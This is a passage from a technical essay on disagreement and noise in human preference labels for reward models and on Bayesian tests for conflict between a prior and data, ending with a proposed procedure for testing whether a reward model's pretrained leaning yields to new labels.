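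Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on the majority labels and measured their confidence in the higher-scored answer. On MultiPref, average confidence was 79% when no rater opposed the majority and 80% when raters disagreed. With a flip rate of 0.1, the formula for P(flip) would give a contrary label about a 30% probability of being a flip in both cases, even though real disagreement is far more likely in the second. Training on every rater's label lowered average confidence to 67% and 66% respectively, which still didn't separate the two kinds of pair.

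The size of the margin also didn't help identify contested pairs. Given one contested pair and one other pair, the standard reward model had the smaller margin on the contested one 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on all the raters' labels to predict a mean and a variance for each answer's score, and it reached 62% and 58% with no loss of accuracy on the labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also uses labels from several raters per pair, training on the share who chose each answer in four datasets. These shares show that a pair is contested, but they would be 60/40 for both the greetings and the recipes.

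### Topic and the form of the question

The subject of a question affects how likely a contrary label is to be an error. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish questions about observable facts, such as how often a name appears in a document, from questions whose answers depend on a person's background and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. They treat disagreement about facts as error to reduce and disagreement rooted in beliefs as information to keep, though they accept that raters also make mistakes on subjective tasks. They warn against using rigid definitions to force agreement. In one study of television violence, strict rules produced high agreement between raters but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama.

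Reward models also follow people's opinions less closely on subjective questions. For 150 pairs of answers, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked three people to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. The comparison is small and relies on three people's guesses about what others would prefer.

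Forcing a choice can make two acceptable answers look like a right one and a wrong one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers got majority approval. That figure alone doesn't establish shared views, because participants accepted 65% of answers overall. If each verdict had been independent, with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would have met the same criterion. The participants' written reasons are more persuasive. Malaysia's independence can date from 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, so a rater who rejects either date hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

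### Stated reasons

Reasons are most useful when raters later review them. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explain each label. At least a month later, the annotators reviewed all the explanations, anonymized and including their own. They upheld 89% of their own. A label counted as an error only if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation for it. Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 were errors. With those removed, the 500 items still had an average of 1.5 labels each.

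This procedure comes close to a direct test of whether a label expresses the rater's considered judgment. Other people's verdicts are a poor substitute, since a majority of the other annotators accepted only 83% of the explanations. Automatic methods for finding errors did much worse than people, and GPT-4, the best system tested, also fell short. The task was about logic, so the error rate may not carry over to preferences.

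A reason that a rater gives immediately is weaker evidence. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices, but sometimes secretly showed them the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet. People can evidently give a convincing reason for a choice they never made. However, the experiment doesn't show that their original choices were random, and some participants who missed a swap gave reasons that matched the answer they had originally chosen.

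### Attention checks and spam filters

Attention checks catch some careless raters by asking questions with obvious answers, such as how similar two identical texts are. Many developers instead try to identify careless raters from their labels. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this on two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers through quality checks. One contains ratings of chatbot safety by 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other is a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers. The researchers considered 22 datasets but could obtain only these two with the necessary records.

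On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On the safety ratings, two of the three filters helped a little, working best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters. Removing more than about 5% moved the average labels further from those of the genuine raters. The filters often removed people who disagreed with the majority while leaving spammers in place.

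Most spammers gave about the same mix of answers as everyone else. Those who stood out were less random than genuine raters, often giving nearly the same answer throughout. On a subjective task, a filter based on agreement can rank a spammer who always clicks the most common answer above a thoughtful dissenter, because the spammer agrees with other people more often. Evidence from outside the labels, such as attention checks, avoids this problem, though a careful person can fail a check by accident.

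### Disagreement between groups

If people in one group keep making the same contrary choice, carelessness is a less likely explanation. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) builds this idea into a statistical model. It assumes that each group of raters has its own correct label for each item. A rater either gives the group's label or, with a probability that varies from person to person, ignores the item and answers from habit. The model estimates the groups' labels and the raters' reliability together, so a rater can be scored as reliable even if their group disagrees with the majority.

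Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated raters, 80% from one group and 20% from another, with five labels per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, standard methods lost the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, one of the filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested.

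Small groups need many more labels per item. In simulations where the groups disagreed on 20% of items and raters ignored the item 10% of the time, NUTMEG needed five labels per item to reach 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of raters. For a group that made up 10%, it needed more than 15. Copying the majority's labels would have been right about 80% of the time. Small groups are harder mostly because random sampling often misses them: five randomly chosen raters include nobody from a 10% group in 59% of cases. Recruiting more people from the small group solves this with fewer labels than collecting more from everyone.

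On real data, NUTMEG helped a classifier predict how different groups would rate politeness, but it made no significant difference for offensiveness. The developer has to define the groups, and NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group shares one view. If people who prefer short answers are scattered across all ages and both sexes, a model that groups raters by age or sex will tend to treat them as unreliable. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that this could be common, since it attributes much of the variation in labels to how individuals respond to particular items and less to group characteristics alone.

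### What behaviour can't settle

More labels of the same kind would not remove every ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

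Suppose a rater chooses the shorter answer every time, including on every retest. At least three explanations fit:

- The rater likes short answers and chooses what they like.
- The rater likes long answers and always chooses the one they like less.
- The rater has no preference and clicks the shorter answer by habit.

All three predict the same choice on every future pair. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. In the extreme case, the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

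Choosing the simplest explanation would probably not lead to a realistic account of the rater. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two changes of sign, one in what the rater wants and one in how the rater acts on it, so the two are almost equally simple. The habit explanation is among the simplest of all. A realistic account would probably be more complex than the absurd explanations because it would have to specify many biases in detail, including how strong each one is in different situations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the absurd explanations for any programming language in which such sign changes are short to write, but they only argue for the claim about realistic accounts.

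Estimates of the flip rate avoid the same ambiguity only by assuming that raters choose what they prefer more often than not. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They think people must share many of them, because people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

Each check on raters adds an assumption. Developers who retest raters assume that a real preference lasts until the second session, and those who rely on a later review assume that the second judgment has more authority than the first. Developers can also measure how often raters fail at tasks with a known goal, such as choosing the answer with the correct sum, and assume that the raters make similar mistakes on questions of taste. That would help distinguish carelessness from preference, but someone who is careful with sums may still choose carelessly between two poems.

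Treating the scores of the person who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 as noise requires only mild assumptions, and few people would object to discounting them. A rater who consistently picks the longer answer without reading either is a harder case, because whether any of those labels are mistakes depends on what the developer counts as a preference. Some are mistakes if a preference is a choice the rater would stand by after reading, but none are if it is whatever the rater consistently picks. The developer's definition becomes part of the likelihood, which has to be adequate before a conflict with the labels can be attributed to the prior.

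## Statistical tests for conflict between a prior and data

An analyst who has written a prior as a probability distribution can test whether the labels contradict it. Statisticians call this prior-data conflict when the likelihood is adequate but the data favor parameter values that are very improbable under the prior. The tests apply directly only to explicit priors, not to pretrained weights.

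Suppose an analyst believes that about 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The analyst's prior for the true share, θ, is a beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2, which has a mean of 0.90 and carries as much weight as 20 votes. Twenty raters then vote once each, and only 8 choose A. The posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 26 and 14, which has a mean of 0.65. Under this posterior, the probability that most people prefer A is 97%, even though 12 of the 20 raters chose B.

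### Comparing the data with what the prior predicts

The basic idea of the tests comes from Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, who described scientific learning as a repeated alternation between criticism and estimation. A Bayesian model provides for both, because the joint probability of the data y and the unknown θ splits into two factors:

p(y, θ) = p(y) × p(θ | y).

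The first factor, the prior predictive distribution, gives the probability of each possible dataset before any data arrive. Analysts use it to check the model, and they use the second factor, the posterior, to estimate θ. To sample from the prior predictive distribution, the analyst draws a value of θ from the prior, simulates 20 votes with that value, and repeats. If the real votes look unlike nearly all the simulated ones, some part of the model is probably wrong.

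The posterior can't replace this comparison, because normalizing it divides by p(y) and so removes the information about how improbable the data were. Box (1982) held that Bayesian methods completely solve estimation but can't handle the most essential part of model criticism, which requires comparing the observed data with other data the model could have produced.

### Telling a faulty prior from a faulty likelihood

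Box's comparison tests the prior and the likelihood together, so a poor result doesn't show which one is wrong. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) treats the two problems separately. Enough further data can overcome a prior that puts most of its probability on values the data make implausible, but if the data did not come from the assumed process, only a different model will help.

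Their method uses a minimal sufficient statistic, the most condensed summary of the data that still determines the likelihood. For the 20 votes, this is the number of raters who chose A, because the likelihood θ⁸(1 − θ)¹² is the same whatever order the votes came in. If t is that number, the joint probability splits into three factors:

p(y, θ) = m(t) × p(θ | t) × p(y | t),

where m is the prior predictive distribution of the count.

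The last factor doesn't depend on θ or the prior, so we can use it to test the likelihood alone. If the raters vote independently and all have the same probability of choosing A, the 125,970 possible orders of 8 votes for A and 12 for B are equally probable. Suppose the first eight raters all chose A and the other twelve all chose B. The chance of two solid blocks like this would be 2 in 125,970, whatever the prior on θ. Perhaps someone changed the instructions after the eighth rater.

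The first factor, m(t), tests the prior. Evans and Moshonov's check calculates

P(m(T) ≤ m(t_obs)),

where t_obs is the observed count and T is a count drawn from m. This tail probability is the total probability of all the counts that the prior makes no more probable than the observed one. For a beta prior with parameters a and b and n votes,

m(t) = C(n, t) × B(a + t, b + n − t) / B(a, b),

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t raters out of n and B is the beta function. The table gives the results for the analyst's prior.

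| Votes for A out of 20 | Prior predictive probability | Tail probability | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.231 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 18 | 0.198 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.085 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| 14 | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.65 |

The tail probability for eight votes is about 1 in 3,300. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the analyst would conclude that there is a conflict at 13 votes or fewer.

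The likelihood should be checked first because, as Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019) point out in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, no prior can produce sound conclusions from a poor model. With preference labels, however, this check can miss recording errors. If the recording process reverses each vote with the same probability, the order of the votes is as random as before, so testing the order can't detect the flips, and they look like a fault in the prior. With a flip rate of 0.2, about what the small retest of raters suggested, the probability of eight or fewer recorded votes for A rises from 0.0003 to 0.003. That is still very low, so flips at this rate wouldn't explain the conflict.

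### What a small tail probability means

The figure of 0.0003 is a tail probability, which measures surprise and not evidence, as Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016) emphasize in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*. It is not the probability that the prior is right. To weigh evidence, the analyst needs to compare the prior with an alternative. A uniform prior, which treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives each of the 21 possible counts a probability of 1/21. Eight votes are 233 times as probable under the uniform prior as under the analyst's, which is strong evidence for the uniform prior over the analyst's but doesn't show that the uniform prior is a good one.

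*bayprior* (Penn, 2026) presents software for justifying priors in clinical trials. The software reports Box's tail probability p, with a default threshold of 0.05, and the surprisal, −log₂ p. For the eight votes, the surprisal is 11.7 bits, slightly less than for twelve heads in a row from a fair coin. The software also reports three other measures, but Penn warns that all five depend on the distance between the prior and the data relative to their spreads, so they aren't five independent pieces of evidence. The measures also rely on a normal approximation, which would give a tail probability of 0.00009 for the eight votes instead of 0.0003.

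A vague prior passes Evans and Moshonov's check whatever the data. Under the uniform prior, every count is equally probable, so the tail probability is always 1. An analyst could avoid all conflict by choosing a vague prior, but Abdelrazeq, Al-Labadi and Alzaatreh (2019), in *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean*, caution that this biases the analysis. They measure the evidence for a hypothesized value by dividing its posterior density by its prior density. A ratio above 1 is evidence in favour of the value.

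For example, a normal prior might be centred on the hypothesized value, with the sample average two standard errors away. If the prior's standard deviation equals one standard error, the ratio is 0.52, which counts against the hypothesis. If the prior is 100 times as wide, the same data give a ratio of 13.5 and appear to support the hypothesis.

### Why the posterior hides a conflict

The posterior alone doesn't reveal that the prior in the example was badly wrong. An analyst with a Beta(13, 7) prior, which has a mean of 0.65, would reach the same posterior if 13 of 20 raters chose A, even though that prior and the data agree perfectly and the tail probability is 1.

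The beta prior is conjugate to this likelihood, so the posterior is also a beta distribution. Its mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share, here halfway between 0.90 and 0.40, and its sample size is 40 whether or not the two agree. An analyst whose firm belief conflicts badly with the data has reason to become less certain, but conjugate updating only averages the two. With a normal prior and normal data of known variance, even the width of the posterior is the same for every possible result.

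*Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (Wang, Evans and Nott, 2025) describes work on this insensitivity by Walter and Augustin and, later, by Walter and Coolen. One remedy is to replace the single prior with a set of priors, so that a conflict produces a wider range of conclusions. Suppose the set contains every beta prior with a mean of 0.90 and a prior sample size between 5 and 50. If 18 of 20 raters choose A, the posterior mean is 0.90 for every prior in the set. If only 8 choose A, it ranges from 0.50 to 0.76.

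The strength of the prior therefore matters most when the prior is wrong. In *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) study a family of Bayesian methods that depend as little as possible on the prior. They show that these methods' conclusions are robust to the choice of prior when the prior does not conflict with the data, but may not be when it does. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) gives this as a reason to run Evans and Moshonov's check.

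The posterior predictive check can also miss a conflict. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) describes it as the most widely used Bayesian model check. It compares the observed data with new data simulated from the posterior. The observed data have already shaped the posterior, so the check uses them twice and is too lenient. In the example, the posterior predictive probability of eight or fewer votes for A is 0.046, about 150 times the prior predictive probability.

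### Measuring how far the data moved the prior

Nott, Wang and colleagues base their check on how much the data change the analyst's beliefs. They measure the change with a family of divergences between the prior and the posterior. The best-known member is the KL divergence, here the average log ratio of posterior to prior density:

KL(y) = ∫ p(θ | y) × log[p(θ | y) / g(θ)] dθ,

where g is the prior density. In the example the divergence is 3.86. If 18 raters had chosen A, it would have been 0.11.

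A large divergence is not a sign of conflict by itself, because informative data should change beliefs, especially when the prior is vague. Nott, Wang and colleagues therefore calibrate the observed divergence against those that data simulated from the prior would produce:

P(KL(Y) ≥ KL(y_obs)), with Y drawn from the prior predictive distribution.

Under the Beta(18, 2) prior, the average divergence after 20 votes is 0.33, and only counts of eight or fewer give a divergence of at least 3.86. The tail probability is again 0.0003.

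The two checks don't always agree. For continuous data, the result of Evans and Moshonov's check can depend on how the analyst expresses the sufficient statistic. Taking a measurement's logarithm stretches some parts of the scale more than others, which changes the densities and therefore which outcomes count as less probable than the observed one. The divergence is the same for every choice of sufficient statistic because it depends on the data only through the posterior.

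But the divergence check can give odd results with a uniform prior. One version uses the largest log ratio instead of the average. If 100 raters voted unanimously, this version would give a tail probability of 2/101, or about 0.02, even though the prior makes every count equally probable. Nott, Wang and colleagues find this strange but attribute it to the check's behaviour in large samples.

As votes accumulate, the tail probability from Evans and Moshonov's check approaches

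P(g(θ) ≤ g(θ*)),

where θ* is the true share and θ is a draw from the prior. This measures how far out in the tails of the prior the truth lies. The limit for the divergence check is the same, except that it divides each density by the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine θ near a given value. The only prior that can never conflict with the data in this limit is one proportional to that square root, known as the Jeffreys prior. For a share, the Jeffreys prior is higher near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior, which is why the divergence check can object to a unanimous vote.

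With a large enough sample, an ordinary significance test rejects any hypothesis that is even slightly false, but the conflict checks don't reject every prior whose mean is wrong. If the analyst's prior mean is 0.90 and the true share is 0.8, the tail probability from Evans and Moshonov's check approaches 0.087, not zero, as the number of voters grows. The limit is 0.01 for a true share of 0.7 and just under one in a million for 0.4.

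A large sample can also keep a conflict from having much effect on the estimate, even though the conflict remains. If 800 of 2,000 raters choose A, the posterior mean is 0.405, close to the observed share of 0.400, but the tail probability is still about one in a million. Evans and Moshonov also examine when an analyst can ignore the effects of a conflict. Nott, Seah and colleagues argue that even a harmless conflict deserves attention, because it may reveal a mistake in how the analyst chose the prior. An analyst who looks only at the final estimate would miss that mistake and might repeat it on a question with fewer votes.

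### Locating the conflict

Many priors have more than one level. An analyst might assume that the share of people who prefer the more detailed of two answers varies by topic around an overall average, and place a prior on that average. A conflict with the data could mean that one topic is unusual or that the analyst was wrong about the average.

Nott, Wang and colleagues check the levels separately. For the upper level, they apply the ordinary divergence check to the overall average. For the lower level, they calculate how far the data move the belief about one topic when the upper-level quantities are held at each plausible value, then average the results over the posterior for those quantities. They compare this average with the same calculation on simulated data, which they generate by drawing the upper-level quantities from their posterior and the lower-level quantities from their prior.

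Nott, Wang and colleagues tested the lower-level check on deaths after complex operations on children at 12 hospitals, using data from the public inquiry into the Bristol Royal Infirmary. In the model, each hospital's death rate, on a log-odds scale, varied normally around a common value. Bristol had a tail probability of 0.010, while no other hospital's was below 0.17. When they left each hospital's own data out of the estimate of the general pattern, Bristol's tail probability fell to 0.002, probably because its deaths no longer inflated the estimated variation between hospitals. The lowest of 12 values will often be small by chance, but 0.002 is below even the strict threshold of 0.05/12, about 0.004.

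Data sources can also conflict with one another. This is common in evidence synthesis, where researchers combine several indirect sources to estimate something they can't observe directly, such as the severity of an influenza outbreak. In *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, Presanis and colleagues developed node-splitting, a general method for finding such conflicts. The method estimates one quantity twice, once from its own data and once from everything else in the model, and then calculates how often a draw from one estimate exceeds a draw from the other.

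In the example with 20 raters, the analyst would compare draws from the Beta(18, 2) prior with draws from an estimate based only on the votes. If that estimate starts from a uniform prior, its draws exceed those from the Beta(18, 2) prior 0.017% of the time. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives 0.0003, which matches the earlier result to one significant figure. A different starting prior would change the answer somewhat.

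Node-splitting shows where a conflict lies but reveals little about its nature. Yang, Nott and Presanis therefore combine it with a check from Nott, Seah and colleagues that can target particular faults. The analyst makes the prior one member of a larger family, indexed by a number γ, and calculates how fast the log probability of the data would change if γ moved away from its original value:

S(y) = d/dγ log p(y | γ).

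Let γ be the prior's mean, with the prior sample size fixed at 20. The slope S averages zero over data simulated from the original prior. It is −2.5 when 18 raters choose A and −36 when 8 do. A negative slope means that a lower prior mean would have made the votes more probable. An analyst worried about overconfidence could instead let γ be the prior sample size. Yang, Nott and Presanis found in simulations that the combined method effectively detected inconsistencies between data sources, and they applied it to a model of influenza severity.

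### Power-scaling

The divergence check needs a posterior for every simulated dataset, and in a complex model each one may take a long time to compute. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose a diagnostic that needs less computation because it uses only the posterior from the real data. The analyst raises the prior density to a power α close to 1, leaves the likelihood unchanged, and observes how the posterior changes, then does the same to the likelihood with the prior unchanged. A power above 1 strengthens that part of the model, and a power below 1 weakens it. For the likelihood, this is like having more or less data.

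Raising a beta prior with parameters s₁ and s₂ to the power α gives another beta distribution, with parameters αs₁ − α + 1 and αs₂ − α + 1. The table shows the posterior mean in the example for powers of ½ and 2. These are much further from 1 than the powers used in practice, to make the effect easy to see.

| Change to the model | 8 of 20 choose A | 18 of 20 choose A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.90 |
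| Prior to the power ½ | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Prior to the power 2 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Likelihood to the power ½ | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood to the power 2 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

With eight votes, strengthening the prior raises the posterior mean, and strengthening the likelihood lowers it by about as much. These opposite shifts indicate that the prior and the data conflict. If the posterior instead responds to the prior but hardly at all to the likelihood, the problem is that the data contain little information about the quantity being estimated.

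Most software represents a posterior as many random draws, so the analyst can strengthen the prior slightly without refitting the model. Each draw is reweighted by its prior density raised to the power α − 1. Kallioinen and colleagues then measure the distance between the old and new posteriors per doubling of α, and treat a value of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal distribution, a value of 0.05 corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations. In the example with eight votes, strengthening the prior shifts the mean by about 1.2 posterior standard deviations per doubling, and strengthening the likelihood shifts it by nearly as much.

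Sensitivity to both parts suggests conflict but doesn't prove it. In the example with 18 votes, the prior carries as much weight as the votes, so strengthening either one would narrow the posterior noticeably even though the two agree. The direction the mean moves is more informative.

Kallioinen and colleagues show how an analyst can accidentally create a conflict between prior and data. They predicted people's body fat from 13 measurements and gave every coefficient the same prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates all looked reasonable, but the coefficient for wrist size was sensitive to both the prior (0.12) and the likelihood (0.09). Wrist size varies much less than abdomen size (variances of 0.83 and 102.65), so a one-unit difference in wrist size can go with a larger difference in body fat, and the prior restricted that coefficient more than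 intended. After they scaled the priors to the data, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the sensitivity to the prior disappeared.

Such a change is defensible when the original prior was a default that nobody had thought about. Kallioinen and colleagues say it may not be appropriate for a prior based on real knowledge, and they warn against adjusting priors repeatedly until the warnings stop. They list less informative priors and heavy-tailed priors as options when a change is justified. Power-scaling can also miss problems, because it only strengthens or weakens a distribution and can't, for instance, move only its centre.

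### Models without a usable likelihood

Researchers can simulate data from some models, such as one of how toads move between their refuges, but cannot calculate the likelihood. Wang, Evans and Nott extend conflict checks to such models by training neural networks on simulated pairs of parameter values and data summaries. Once trained, the networks approximate the posterior for any dataset with little extra computation, which makes them practical for checks that need a posterior for each of hundreds of simulated datasets.

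Their method also replaces the single prior with a class of priors, which includes every distribution whose shape fits between a lower and an upper curve. They test whether the whole class conflicts with the data, and separately whether the two priors at its boundaries do. A wide class, like a vague prior, rarely shows conflict.

When the likelihood is intractable, analysts often can't find a sufficient statistic, so the result can depend on their choice of summary statistics. Wang, Evans and Nott illustrate this with five counts, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, and a Poisson model, in which the mean and variance both equal θ. The sample mean is 1 and the sample variance is 5, so the model is probably wrong. When they summarized the data by the mean alone, the tail probability for the class of priors was 0.998, which shows no conflict. With the variance alone, it was 0.164, which they interpret as some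 conflict with the prior, although their diagnostics suggested that one of the neural approximations was unreliable in this case.

To find the real fault, they tested whether the mean and the variance conflicted. They chose new priors compatible with a variance of 5, updated them on the variance, and treated the results as priors to check against the mean. The tail probabilities for the two boundary priors were 0.003 and 0.039, which correctly indicated a problem with the Poisson model. The check on the whole class of priors gave 0.793 and did not detect the problem. An analyst who had used only the variance might have blamed the prior for a fault in the likelihood.

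## Testing a reward model for a prior that does not yield

Tests of prior-data conflict need an explicit prior. A reward model has only weights, so a tester has to build a substitute prior from the model's predictions. No published study seems to have run such a test on a reward model's pretrained leanings. The closest work using neural networks, by Wang, Evans and Nott, still relies on priors that the analyst supplies.

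The procedure below combines the tests with experiments that researchers have run for other purposes.

1. Choose a class of answer pairs and have several people judge each pair.
2. Train reward models from different base models without any labels from that class, and turn their predictions into a prior predictive distribution.
3. Compare the votes with that distribution.
4. Add labels from the class in growing amounts and see whether the scores follow.
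5. Change the weight of the labels, and of the penalty that holds the model near its starting point, as in power-scaling.
6. Check whether the labels that the model still contradicts cluster by rater group or topic.

Researchers have already done step 1 and parts of steps 2 and 4. They have collected many votes per pair, trained matched reward models from different bases, and trained them on growing amounts of general preference data. The remaining parts extend this work and are untested: holding out one class and adding it back, building the predictive distribution, running the conflict test, power-scaling a reward model, and sorting its remaining errors by group.

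### Votes and predictions for one class

In the earlier example, users are in a hurry and each pair has one thorough answer and one short one. The tester should define this class of pairs by its content before seeing any votes, since selecting pairs because people and the model disagree on them would guarantee a conflict.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides the kind of votes that step 1 needs. Its researchers had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and compared the judgments with the scores of six leading reward models. The models' scores correlated less well with people's average judgments on pairs where raters disagreed. This is weak evidence of a fault in the models, because average judgments vary less among contested pairs, and that alone lowers a correlation. A correlation also can't reveal a uniform leaning, since adding 2 to every margin in favour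 of the thorough answer would leave it unchanged. (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the paper's main claim, that language models give very similar answers, but that dispute doesn't affect the usefulness of the votes.)

For step 2, the tester averages σ(Δ) over the class to get each model's predicted share of people who prefer the thorough answer. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, found average calibration errors below 0.1 for two Qwen models. An error close to 0.1 would still be too large for this test, so the tester should first rescale the margins using pairs with several votes each from other classes.

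A leaning found this way may come from the other preference labels rather than the base model. Training each base model on two preference datasets would help show which is responsible. A leaning that changes with the dataset probably comes from the labels, and one that changes with the base model probably comes from pretraining or instruction tuning.

### A prior worth 110 votes

Suppose reward models built on five base models predict that 86%, 90%, 93%, 88% and 92% of people will prefer the thorough answer. The mean is 0.898 and the variance is 0.00082. A beta distribution with mean m and variance v has a prior sample size of m(1 − m)/v − 1, which is about 111 here. Rounding gives Beta(99, 11), with a mean of 0.90 and a prior sample size of 110 votes.

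Five predictions give only a rough estimate of the variance. If they are draws from a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the prior sample size runs from about 12 to 310 votes.

The 110 votes measure how closely the five models agree. The purpose of step 4 is to measure how many labels it would take to change any one model's scores. The votes can't show this, because five models could agree exactly and still all change their scores after a few labels.

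In step 3, the tester applies Evans and Moshonov's check to the votes. The formula assumes independent votes, but 25 votes on one pair tend to resemble each other. The simplest solution is to take one vote from each pair, each from a different person, and keep the remaining votes for checking reliability. If 14 of 20 such votes favour the thorough answer, the tail probability under Beta(99, 11) is 0.019, a conflict at the usual threshold of 0.05. Under the Beta(18, 2) prior from the previous section, which has the same mean, the tail probability was 0.053, just above the threshold.

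### Why the models agree too closely

The variance between the models reflects only the errors they don't share. If all five learned from similar text and overestimate the appeal of thorough answers by ten points, that error doesn't appear in the variance. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the variance between models estimates only (1 − ρ)σ². To recover σ², the tester has to divide this variance by 1 − ρ.

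Language models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about two percentage points, and more accurate models agreed more. Using base models from five companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

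*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Using that correlation in the example raises the variance from 0.00082 to 0.0036 and lowers the prior sample size from 110 votes to about 25. The correlation is probably too high for this purpose, because even independent forecasters all miss in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. A correlation of 0.5 would give a prior sample size of about 55 votes.

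| Votes for the thorough answer, out of 20 | Tail probability, prior worth 110 votes | Tail probability, prior worth 25 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| 12 | 0.0014 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.00006 | 0.0013 |

A prior that is too narrow causes false alarms, and more votes make the problem worse. Suppose the true share varies across classes as Beta(18, 2), but the tester uses Beta(99, 11). With 20 votes, the check flags a conflict in about 5% of classes, when the tester would expect 2%. With a very large number of votes, it flags a conflict in about 40% of classes instead of the expected 5%.

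It would be better to measure the models' errors directly. The tester can take other classes that already have many votes, record how far the models' average prediction was from the actual share in each, and use the typical error as the width of the prior. This width accounts for errors the models share, provided the other classes are about as hard to predict as the one being tested.

Building several reward models from one base model would make the spread even less informative. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained several reward models from the same language model, each with different initial values in the final layer. The models' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors, and Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared starting point was the reason. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models from different pretraining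 runs differ more but still share some biases.

### Adding labels from the class

Step 4 measures how much a model's leaning changes as it trains on more labels from the class. The tester trains copies of a reward model with, say, 0, 100, 200, 400 and 800 of these labels mixed into the other data, then measures the predicted share on pairs from the class that no copy trained on. Every copy should train for the same number of steps, unlike in the published runs with growing datasets.

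The beta distribution gives a benchmark. If 40% of people prefer the thorough answer, an analyst with the Beta(99, 11) prior would lower the estimate from 0.90 to 0.65 after 110 labels and to 0.50 after 440. For a reward model, the tester can work backwards from the observed change. If the predicted share was m before the new labels and is s after n of them, and the raters' share is v, the model has moved as far as an analyst whose prior sample size is

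N = n × (s − v)/(m − s).

A model that goes from 0.90 to 0.80 after 500 labels has an N of 2,000. N depends on the training settings as well as the model, since a higher learning rate or another pass through the data would lower it.

N also helps distinguish a firm prior from a stuck one. With a firm prior, N is large but roughly constant, so enough labels will change the estimate. With a stuck prior, N grows in proportion to the number of labels, which means additional labels have no effect. For example, if the predicted share stops at 0.88, N is 12,000 after 500 labels and 24,000 after 1,000. A loss that allows for flipped labels can produce this pattern when the model starts with a large margin.

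A model may fail to follow new labels because training was too short, so the tester also needs a control. A second class with the same number of labels, on which the model starts out undecided, would be suitable. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether language models accept a new definition of a familiar word. The test and control conditions have the same correct answer and the same tempting wrong answer, but the definition conflicts with the word's usual meaning only in the test condition.

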